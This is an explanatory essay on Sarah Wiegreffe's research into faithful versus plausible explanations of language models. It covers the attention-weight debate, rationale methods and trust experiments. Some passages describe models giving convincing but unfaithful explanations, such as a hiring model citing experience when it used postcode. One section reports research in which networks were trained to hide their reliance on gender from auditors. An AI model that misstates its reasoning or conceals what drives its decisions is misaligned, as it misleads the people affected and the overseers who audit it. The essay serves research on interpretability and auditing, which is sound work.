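# Sarah Wiegreffe on faithful and plausible explanations of language models

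## Two standards for an explanation, and why Wiegreffe asks for both

Sarah Wiegreffe, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, studies how language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, arrive at their outputs. Wiegreffe's central claim is that an explanation of a model's output has to both reflect what the model computed and make sense to the person who reads it.

An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. The model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation it outputs is that they lack experience. A recruiter would find that sensible, since people are often turned down for lack of experience. But the applicant could spend two years gaining experience, apply again from the same address and get the same rejection. If the company instead handed over a complete record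 of the numbers inside the network as it processed the application (called activations), the record would be accurate but nobody could read it.

In this literature, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. It can be highlighted words, a simple set of rules that approximates the model, or a written sentence. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how sensible or convincing people find the explanation; Wiegreffe also calls this "acceptability" in her later writing. Neither depends on whether the output was right, so a faithful explanation of a bad decision gives the bad reason behind it.

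Wiegreffe came to the problem as a first-year doctoral student working with electronic health records, on finding that researchers could not guarantee that the explanations they offered physicians matched the model's reasoning, according to *Making AI More Understandable—and Controllable* (2026), a profile from UMIACS, a Maryland research institute. Wiegreffe earned a doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2022, then was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Wiegreffe moved to the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, as the university had announced in *Sarah Wiegreffe Joins UMD's CS Faculty*.

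### Where the distinction comes from

The worry about plausible but false explanations is older than Wiegreffe's work. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from explanations extracted after the fact. Developers who tune the second kind to please their audience may produce, deliberately or not, "misleading but plausible explanations". In Lipton's human examples, officials credit admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which can disguise racial or gender discrimination.

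A year later, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the user. Herman was mostly worried about how researchers test their methods. If methods get published because they do well in user studies, and other researchers copy them, the field can drift toward explanations that match what users already believe, without anyone intending it.

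Rudin (2018) went furthest, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model based on race could match many of the predictions and yield the explanation "because they are black", even though the original model never used race. Rudin recommends replacing opaque models in high-stakes decisions with ones that people can read. That works best for tables of meaningful features, where Rudin finds that simple models often predict about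 as well as complicated ones. Wiegreffe works on language models, where the complicated model will stay in use, and so has to ask what its explanations should be like.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) examined whether one internal component of a network can explain its predictions. Drawing on Lipton and Rudin, they wrote that the answer depends on whether one wants "*plausible* or *faithful* explanations (or both)". Wiegreffe's later *Research Statement* describes the paper as having proposed that useful explanations must be both, which is a stronger claim than the paper made. In 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that some researchers want only plausibility, and reassured them that the paper's results don't invalidate their work. The demand for both is better read as Wiegreffe's later view.

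In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted that researchers measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. They pictured a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge. They also pointed out that people can't rate faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. Human ratings therefore measure only plausibility.

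Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Explanations lose information by simplifying, so any method will misdescribe what the model did on some input and fail a yes-or-no test. They suggested asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. In the hiring case, the sentence about experience would be partly faithful if experience had influenced the decision but the postcode had influenced it more.

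Wiegreffe's statement presents the same idea in a figure, a "faithfulness spectrum" for different types of explanation, with the aim of making each type as faithful as possible. Wiegreffe calls the figure illustrative, which seems right because there is no agreed scale for faithfulness. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* and found no consensus on how to measure it.

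### The argument for requiring both

The argument in Wiegreffe's research statement starts from the psychologist Denis Hilton's description of explanation as "a three-place predicate: someone explains something to someone". An explanation therefore has an audience, and producing an explanation is partly a problem of communication. The record of activations doesn't qualify, however accurate it is, because it explains nothing to the applicant.

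This premise, though, supports a little less than plausibility as defined above. It shows that the reader must be able to follow the explanation, which is possible without finding it convincing. "We rejected you because of your postcode" is a clear explanation but a terrible reason. If plausibility required every explanation to sound like a good reason, honest accounts of bad decisions would fail the standard because they were honest. Wiegreffe partly handles this by giving the two standards different purposes. Faithful explanations help users find out whether a system deserves trust, and acceptable ones help build trust where the system does deserve it.

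Wiegreffe claims that when an explanation looks reasonable, people assume that the model behind it worked in a reasonable way. Wiegreffe calls this the illusion of explanatory depth, which stretches the term, because the original experiments were about people misjudging their own knowledge. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe those experiments, by Rozenblit and Keil, in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers, wrote out step by step how four of them work, and then rated their own understanding lower than before. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* is closer to Wiegreffe's sense. It suggests that the illusion may grow when people believe a source has given them a deep explanation that is really shallow.

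So the borrowed name is little evidence for the premise, which needs support from elsewhere, and two studies provide some. In *HIVE* (2021), a test of explanations for image-recognition models, participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against candidate answers to 100 common-sense questions, and collected 3,000 ratings from people on a five-point scale of how likely each answer was. Although the arguments contained no new evidence, an argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a full point. Arguments for right answers also lowered the ratings somewhat, possibly because defending the obvious makes people suspicious. The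 results show that fluent text from a model sways people even on matters of common sense, which makes Wiegreffe's premise more likely. But the ratings measure belief in an answer, and Palta and colleagues didn't ask what participants inferred about the model's inner workings.

The last premise, about trust, is that a model that is right only some of the time is useful to people who can tell when to rely on it. For that, Wiegreffe says, they need a mental model of the system accurate enough to predict its successes and failures, and faithful explanations help them form one. Together with the premise about audiences, this implies that a useful explanation must be both faithful and acceptable. Wiegreffe still holds to the faithfulness requirement. In the University of Maryland's *UMD's Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*, Wiegreffe speaks of explanations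 that are "trustworthy by virtue of being faithful to the model's internal computations".

Jacovi and Goldberg had already described a case that casts doubt on this step. Imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because the better-looking highlights accompany the right answers. But the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. Since a user can know when to trust a system without knowing why it did something, an experiment on trust can't establish whether users benefit because the explanations are faithful.

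### The 2022 trust experiment

The research statement cites one experiment for the claim that explanations do calibrate trust. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) used questions that take two steps to answer. One asks for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning, which requires identifying the businessman, Neil Bush, and then his mother, Barbara Bush. The team trained T5-Base, a small language model, to answer such questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. They then asked it the two sub-questions separately, using ones that an earlier project had generated and filtered for quality.

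The idea was that a model that gets the sub-questions wrong has probably got the main question wrong too. This held fairly well across 676 questions. T5-Base answered 85 percent of the sub-questions correctly when it got the main question right, and 64 percent when it got the main question wrong.

To test whether people could use this, Xie and colleagues recruited 50 participants to judge whether the model had answered questions correctly. They picked 100 questions, half of which the model had gotten right, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each participant worked under all five conditions and saw each question only once.

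| What participants saw | Accuracy of their judgments |
|---|---|
| Question and the model's answer | 58.2% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
| Question, sub-questions and sub-answers, without the main answer | 53.1% |
| The same, plus the source paragraphs | 57.0% |

The 63.5 percent differs significantly from every other condition and is about five points better than seeing the answer alone. The sub-questions alone made no difference. The gain came from catching more of the model's errors, if the recall figures that Xie and colleagues report count "the model is right" as the positive case. Participants caught roughly a third of the errors when they saw only the answer and about 45 percent, still less than half, with the sub-answers.

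The gain also depended on good sub-questions. When 30 new participants worked with sub-questions from three existing automatic systems, their accuracy was 58.3, 57.7 and 53.1 percent, no better than the first group's when it saw only the answer. Xie and colleagues say their results won't carry over fully to real applications until such systems improve.

The team also asked another 30 people to rank the explanations by how well-formed, relevant and informative they were. A system called DecompRC came last on all three counts, behind another called ONUS. Yet participants who saw DecompRC's clumsy sub-questions were significantly better at judging the model than those who saw ONUS's, scoring 57.7 percent against 53.1. The explanations people preferred were less helpful, which is a good reason not to treat preference as a measure of usefulness.

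The experiment doesn't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. The sub-answers are genuine outputs of the model, but they show how well it answers related questions, not how it reached the answer at issue. Xie and colleagues deliberately chose a model that isn't built to work through such questions in steps. In her statement, Wiegreffe says this paper showed that faithful explanations let users calibrate their trust. But the paper showed that high-quality evidence about a model's competence helps people somewhat, on one dataset.

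### When a plausible story is enough

The best-known case for settling for plausibility comes from Riedl, the third author of the trust experiment. Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, observes that people who are asked why they did something have no access to the neural activity that produced the decision, so they make up a story that fits what they know about themselves. Listeners accept the story, knowing that it isn't an exact record. Riedl proposes that machines also give the explanation a person would have given for the same behaviour. Someone who operates a robot without any training in computer science usually wants to know what went wrong and what to do about it, and rarely how the robot works internally. Riedl cites work by Ehsan and colleagues in which humanlike rationales made such users feel more trust and comfort.

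This seems right for many purposes, and Riedl doesn't oversell it, calling rationales "probably only one part of the solution" and leaving open how wrong ones affect trust. But a misleading explanation would also produce comfort and trust. Lyu and colleagues point to experiments on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit, in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender and led users to think the model harmless. The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it seems, because Lipton used human rationales in hiring and admissions as the example of what to avoid.

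Whether a plausible explanation is enough depends on what the listener plans to do with it. A player who asks a video-game character why it turned left loses nothing if the answer is made up. The rejected applicant may want to appeal, and Lipton notes that an explanation is only useful for contesting a decision if it contains claims that someone could show to be false. "You lack experience" contains such a claim. The applicant could disprove it with a list of former employers, but the model would reject the application again because its decision was based on the postcode.

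## 2018 and 2019: can attention weights explain a prediction?

Hospitals attach standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to patients' records, partly for billing. Human coders make mistakes, and the records don't show which words in a doctor's notes justify which code. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the codes from the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients. The network chose from almost 9,000 codes, and about 71 percent of its top eight codes per patient were right.

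For each code, the network computed a separate set of attention weights, numbers summing to one that set how much each part of the text contributes. The team could then offer the four-word phrase with the most weight as the explanation for that code. They showed a physician 100 predicted codes, each with snippets from four unnamed methods, and asked which snippets adequately explained the code. The physician rated 46 of the attention snippets informative and 22 highly informative.

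This is evidence of plausibility only, because the physician could tell whether a snippet was a good reason for the code but not whether the network had relied on it. One of the rival methods did not use the network. It searched the notes for the phrase most similar to the code's official description, and the physician rated 48 of its snippets informative and 20 highly informative. Mullenbach and colleagues helped this method somewhat by leaving out the roughly 12 percent of cases where it found no match. Still, it did about as well as attention, even though it could describe the network's workings only by luck. In the later research statement, Wiegreffe rightly lists the coding work under explanations that are acceptable to users.

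### How attention works in an LSTM classifier

The dispute of 2019 was mainly about another kind of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and carries information along as it goes. A token is roughly a word. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The network first turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The LSTM reads these vectors in both directions and outputs a new vector for each position, called a hidden state, which mixes the token with its neighbours. The attention component scores each hidden state, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The network then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

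h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

It computes the prediction from this sum. Researchers usually display the weights as a heatmap over the text, with darker shading for greater weight.

Heatmaps are easy to misread because each weight belongs to a hidden state, not a word. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a 2020 AIhub article for general readers by Wiegreffe and Pinter, gives the example of a vector at the word "movie" that is only 80 percent "movie", with the other 20 percent coming from "the" and "good". A large weight on that vector doesn't mean that "movie" alone was important.

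### Jain and Wallace's case

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights faithfully explain predictions. Many papers had assumed that they do, and Jain and Wallace cited the medical-coding paper as one example. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that very different weights should produce different predictions.

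They compared attention with two such measures. Gradients measure how much the prediction shifts when a word's input changes very slightly, and leave-one-out scores measure how much it shifts when the word is removed. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

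Attention weights correlated more strongly with gradients in a simpler network that processes each word separately, at about 0.65 on IMDb. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was weaker in the LSTM because it mixes information from neighbouring words. They also acknowledged that a long tail of unimportant words can lower τ, and that neither of the other measures is a ground truth.

Jain and Wallace's better-known experiments changed the attention weights of a trained network and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network put a lot of weight on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights and found a set that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible.

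The search looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that barely changed the prediction. For the change in prediction, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

If the chance that a review is positive goes from 90 to 88 percent, the TVD is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. For the difference between two sets of weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set with the average of the two, ᾱ:

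JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. For example, a three-word text might have weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one case and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) in the other. Their average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). The divergence of the first set from the average is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45), or about 0.46 + 0 − 0.15 = 0.31. By symmetry, the second set has the same divergence, so the JSD is about 0.31. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, reached when the two sets put all their weight on different words.

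For text classification, Jain and Wallace let the prediction change by a TVD of at most 0.01. They still often found attention weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. The main exception was a set of hospital records in which the network had to detect diabetes. When a patient had the disease, a few words clearly indicated it, and moving weight off them changed the prediction.

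### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in a blog post and then, later in 2019, in the paper *Attention is not not Explanation*. There they called the correlation experiments convincing but objected to what Jain and Wallace had concluded from the altered weights.

Training adjusts the component that computes the attention weights along with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones separately for each text. They hadn't shown that any trained network would produce the new weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no reason to treat those weights as an equally good explanation.

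They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. In their words, attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, and the network reduces them to a single number, so it is no surprise that many different weightings give the same result.

Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recounted Jain's answer to this in their joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. That seems the right question for anyone who wants faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accepted it. They wrote that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention doesn't reveal how its inputs lead to its outputs. So their point about multiple explanations defends attention only as a source of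 plausible ones. Whether attention could be faithful depended on whether a trained network could produce such different weights, as Jain and Wallace had done by hand.

### The four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter experimented with LSTM classifiers on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets, each with two possible labels. They scored the classifiers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

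They first checked whether the networks needed attention. They fixed the weights so that every token in a text counted equally, and trained the rest of the network as usual. On AgNews, where the task is to tell world news from business news, F1 was 0.960 with these uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the diabetes records, it was 0.706 with uniform weights and 0.775 with learned ones. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they concluded, and dropped AgNews and the newsgroup posts. They kept SST, a set of film-review sentences, as a borderline case. Keeping SST but dropping the newsgroup posts was a judgment call, since learned weights raised F1 by 0.009 on SST and 0.008 on the newsgroup posts.

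Next they measured how much the weights vary with the random numbers that training starts from. They trained networks from eight different random seeds and compared the weights. On SST the weights hardly changed. On the records of patients without diabetes they changed a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's finding of very different weights for those records less impressive. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe mentioned that one can also read this variation as evidence against attention as an explanation. Neither reading settles much, because two networks may reach the same answer in different ways, and different weights could then be faithful to each.

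To meet their own objection about detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a second network that had to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. Its attention component had to work for the whole dataset, so it couldn't choose weights for each text separately. Training minimised this quantity, summed over the texts:

TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

Here ŷ′ and α′ are the adversary's prediction and weights, and ŷ and α are the original network's. The TVD term penalises the adversary for changing the prediction, the KL term rewards it for changing the weights, and λ scales the KL term.

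Such adversaries did exist. On IMDb, one with λ = 0.0008 had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original network. The average TVD between their predictions was 0.014, but the average JSD between their weights was 0.405, a bigger gap than in the three-word example. The other three datasets gave similar results. On most of them, though, pushing the weights further apart made the predictions match less closely than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. SST was again the exception, since the adversary could change its weights there and still match the predictions almost as well.

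Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether the weights were useful outside the network that had produced them. They built a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and imposed weights on it from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights used in the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
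| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned, so they can't be arbitrary. The adversary's weights usually worked poorly, and on SST and IMDb they did worse than uniform weights. But on the anemia dataset, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anemia, they did as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the large share of positive cases and the few words that identify them. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original's on this dataset than on the others.

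This test measures how well a set of weights picks out words that predict the label, not how a particular LSTM reached its answer. The IMDb adversary in the table had an F1 of 0.905 as a classifier, and it used the same weights that worked so poorly in the simple network. Those weights could still be faithful to the adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that weights which pass the test fulfil "a certain sense of explainability".

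### A mixed verdict

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that adversarial weights do exist for some tasks, which confirmed part of what they had set out to challenge. They wrote that this should give pause to researchers who look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". But because those weights were mostly poor guides, they also concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter.

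The paper left it to researchers whether to seek plausible explanations, faithful ones or both, although Wiegreffe's research statement later described it as asking for both. In the 2020 AIhub article, written much closer to the time, Wiegreffe and Pinter also leave the choice open. They say they had argued that the two kinds of explanation are different and that researchers should be explicit about which they are studying. The article does show their sympathy for faithful explanations. They imagine a system that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. Few users would be satisfied by that explanation, but the system's designers would need to hear it to fix the system.

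### Deceptive attention and later replies

At about the same time, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could exploit the gap between the two. They trained LSTMs to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. An ordinary network put about half of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". They then penalized attention to those words, which cut it to less than 0.1 percent of the total. Accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent, whereas a network given the biographies without the gendered words reached only 93.3 percent.

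The penalised network could still use gender because the LSTM passes information to neighbouring words before attention is applied. In a related task, identifying a person's gender, the team set the attention weights on the gendered words to zero after training, and the LSTM still got over 99 percent of cases right.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when the highlights showed the ordinary weights, and none when they showed the manipulated weights. They trusted the manipulated highlights almost as much as the ordinary ones, rating them 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Highlights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also hid the influence of gender, but got the lowest possible rating, 1.00, because they usually put all the weight on one uninformative word.

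These networks computed the misleading weights themselves, so the objection about detached weights doesn't apply. An auditor therefore can't trust attention weights from a developer who wants to hide which words a network relies on. But Pruthi and colleagues had to train the networks to produce misleading weights, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces such weights.

The debate soon produced a large literature, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Is Attention Explanation?*. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. The review describes work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that attention explains little when a network classifies a single text. When a network translates or compares two texts, altering the weights does much more damage, so attention looks more like an explanation.

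The review by Bibal and colleagues also reports a challenge to the correlation results, which both sides had accepted in 2019. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five newer ways of measuring which words matter. According to the review, they found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that agreement isn't a good test of an explanation. If they are right, a low correlation with another method is weak evidence against attention, because the other method may be the one that is wrong.

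### The 2023 keynote and transformers

Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint keynote at the Big Picture Workshop in Singapore in December 2023. The organisers had asked researchers with often conflicting results to reconcile them on stage, according to one organiser's article in NLP News, *The Big Picture of AI Research*. In their abstract, printed in ACL's *The Big Picture Workshop* (2023), the speakers wrote that there was "no one-size-fits-all answer". They now agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also wrote that, since faithfulness has no ground truth, researchers have to persuade their audience that the properties they test for are meaningful. They described faithfulness and plausibility as separate criteria "with distinct merits", but again did not say that an explanation needs both.

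Jain and Wiegreffe were less hopeful about attention as an explanation of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The LSTM classifiers had one set of attention weights per prediction, whereas a transformer has many layers, each with several parallel attention heads, and every head computes a set of weights for every token. They gave the example of a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each and so produces 160,000 sets of weights for an input of 100 tokens. Researchers who studied BERT, an early transformer, often looked only at the last layer and combined its heads, which leaves out most of the attention in the network.

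The danger of deception still applies, since Pruthi and colleagues also got BERT to hide its use of gendered words without losing accuracy. The tasks have changed too. Highlighting words in a film review can show what decided the prediction, but it explains little when a model answers an exam question from knowledge that isn't in the text. Jain and Wiegreffe concluded that attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, but they thought it still mattered for learning how transformers work in general, such as how attention heads help a model copy words from earlier in a text.

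## 2020 to 2022: rationales, and how later work tested them

The four researchers who had argued in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions later built a classifier together. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) designed a system whose final classifier receives only the words given as its explanation, rather than trying to explain an existing network by its weights. Such a selection of words from the input is called an extractive rationale.

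In their method, FRESH, they train a BERT network on the full texts and use its attention or gradients to score every token. They then keep a fixed share of each text as a snippet, either the highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken passage with the highest total score. A film review of 730 words, for example, might be cut to a passage of about 220. They then train a new classifier that receives only the snippets.

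The scores don't have to be faithful. If attention picks out the wrong words, the new classifier gets poor snippets and makes more mistakes, but it still can't use any word outside the snippet. Jain and colleagues therefore call the result faithful by construction, and they could use attention without settling whether attention is explanation. The guarantee doesn't extend to the first network, because it read the whole text.

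Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had built a similar system in 2016, but they trained the part that selects words jointly with the part that predicts. This makes training erratic because each word is either kept or dropped, so the selection can't be adjusted gradually. On SST, the better version of their system had F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on the random seed, while FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The table gives average F1 for the best version of each system.

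| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei's system | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AgNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The guarantee hardly lowers the classifier's score on long reviews, where reviewers repeat their verdict many times. On SST, the score drops by nine points because the average sentence has 17 words and the classifier gets only three or four of them.

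Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could label examples from the snippets alone, using 100 examples from each of two tasks and three annotators per example. On Movies, the annotators were right 92 percent of the time with unbroken FRESH snippets and 99 percent with passages that people had chosen. They were also right 84 percent of the time with random passages of the same length, so the ease of the task accounts for much of the 92 percent. On MultiRC, they were right 69 percent of the time with FRESH snippets and 65 percent with random passages. The annotators found FRESH snippets about as readable as random passages. Jain and colleagues treated plausibility as a secondary aim and claimed only that the snippets were "reasonably plausible", which seems fair.

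### Hidden decisions in the selection

In the research statement, Wiegreffe credits this design with "faithfulness guarantees". That is right in a narrow sense, because Jain and colleagues concede that they can show which text the classifier used, but not why the method chose that text or how the classifier used it.

The first of those gaps is the more serious one. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the component that selects the words may already have determined the prediction. In their example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the reviewer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on only "disappointed", and the classifier predicts a negative review. The classifier used only that word, but changing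 "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the result. A hiring system could similarly base its decision on a postcode but pass on only a line about short work experience.

FRESH doesn't rule this out, since its scores come from a network that has processed the whole text and learned to predict the label. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of hidden signals by training another network to predict a system's output from the positions of the selected words alone. For FRESH, it was right 35 percent of the time on AgNews, where chance is 25 percent, and 54 percent on IMDb, where chance is 50. For Lei's system, the IMDb figure was 69 percent. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the classifiers use the positions. The result for FRESH on IMDb is weak evidence of a problem in practice, but it shows that the design allows one.

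Zheng, Booth and colleagues make the same objection with a cruder example in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021). A selector reads the full review, then passes a classifier the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The classifier can learn that code perfectly, but the selected words would be worthless as an explanation.

They also tested how stable the selections are in Lei's system and a later one, but not in FRESH. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 23 percent of cases for Lei's system and 34 percent for the later one. In the later system, most changes involved words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to sentences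 and got 45 of 80 right, about what they would get by guessing.

None of this refutes the guarantee that Jain and colleagues gave, but the guarantee covers only the prediction from the snippet, and a rejected applicant may need to know why the snippet was chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest having a model predict from the full text first, then finding a snippet that leads the same model to the same prediction. The snippet then counts as supporting evidence, without any claim that the model saw nothing else.

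### From highlights to sentences

Some answers can't be explained just by selecting words from the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Nothing in the question states that people meet friends to enjoy themselves, so highlighting its words leaves out the step that matters. A person explained the answer by writing a new sentence, called a free-text rationale: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

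A pipeline in which one model writes a rationale and another answers from the rationale alone would keep FRESH's guarantee. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this by training versions of T5-Base on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with rationales by crowdworkers, and on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On version 1.11 of CoS-E, a model that saw the answer choices and a human-written rationale got 68.6 percent right, while one that also saw the question got 80.8 percent, so the rationales alone were not sufficient. People write explanations for someone who knows the question, so a model that answers without it is doing a different task.

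Part of the twelve-point gap may come from bad data. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) report that the rationale "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" accompanies 529 different items in that version. The gap was 5.6 points in the earlier version 1.0 and about one point on e-SNLI, whose creators had asked for self-contained rationales.

Another weakness of the pipeline is that its first model must explain an answer before one has been chosen. Its rationales led the second model to the right answer for 45 percent of the questions in version 1.11. Rationales from a self-rationalizing model, which produces the answer and the rationale together, did so for 53 percent.

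### Two tests of T5's rationales

A self-rationalizing model's explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues pointed out that a large network could learn to answer questions and to imitate human rationales as two separate skills. They proposed two tests that a model should pass if the skills are connected.

Both tests need a way to score rationales automatically. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and a rationale, and took the difference:

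quality = accuracy(question + rationale) − accuracy(question)

On CoS-E 1.11, human rationales scored 19.1 points and the self-rationalizing model's own rationales scored −6.1, so the model's rationales made the correct answer harder to find. The negative score is weaker evidence against the model's rationales than it seems, because the score counts correct answers, and a rationale that faithfully supports a wrong answer lowers it.

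The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the answer fails while the rationale stays intact, or the reverse, the two can't depend closely on each other. On CoS-E 1.0, both held up at noise variances up to 15 and failed at 20 and above. At 15, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

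The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to rank the input words by their effect on the answer. They masked the top 10, 20 or 30 percent throughout the data, retrained the model, and measured how much more the rationales worsened than when random words were masked. Then they did the reverse, masking the words that mattered most for the rationale and measuring the effect on the answers. Masking the top-ranked words did more damage than masking random ones in both directions and on all three datasets.

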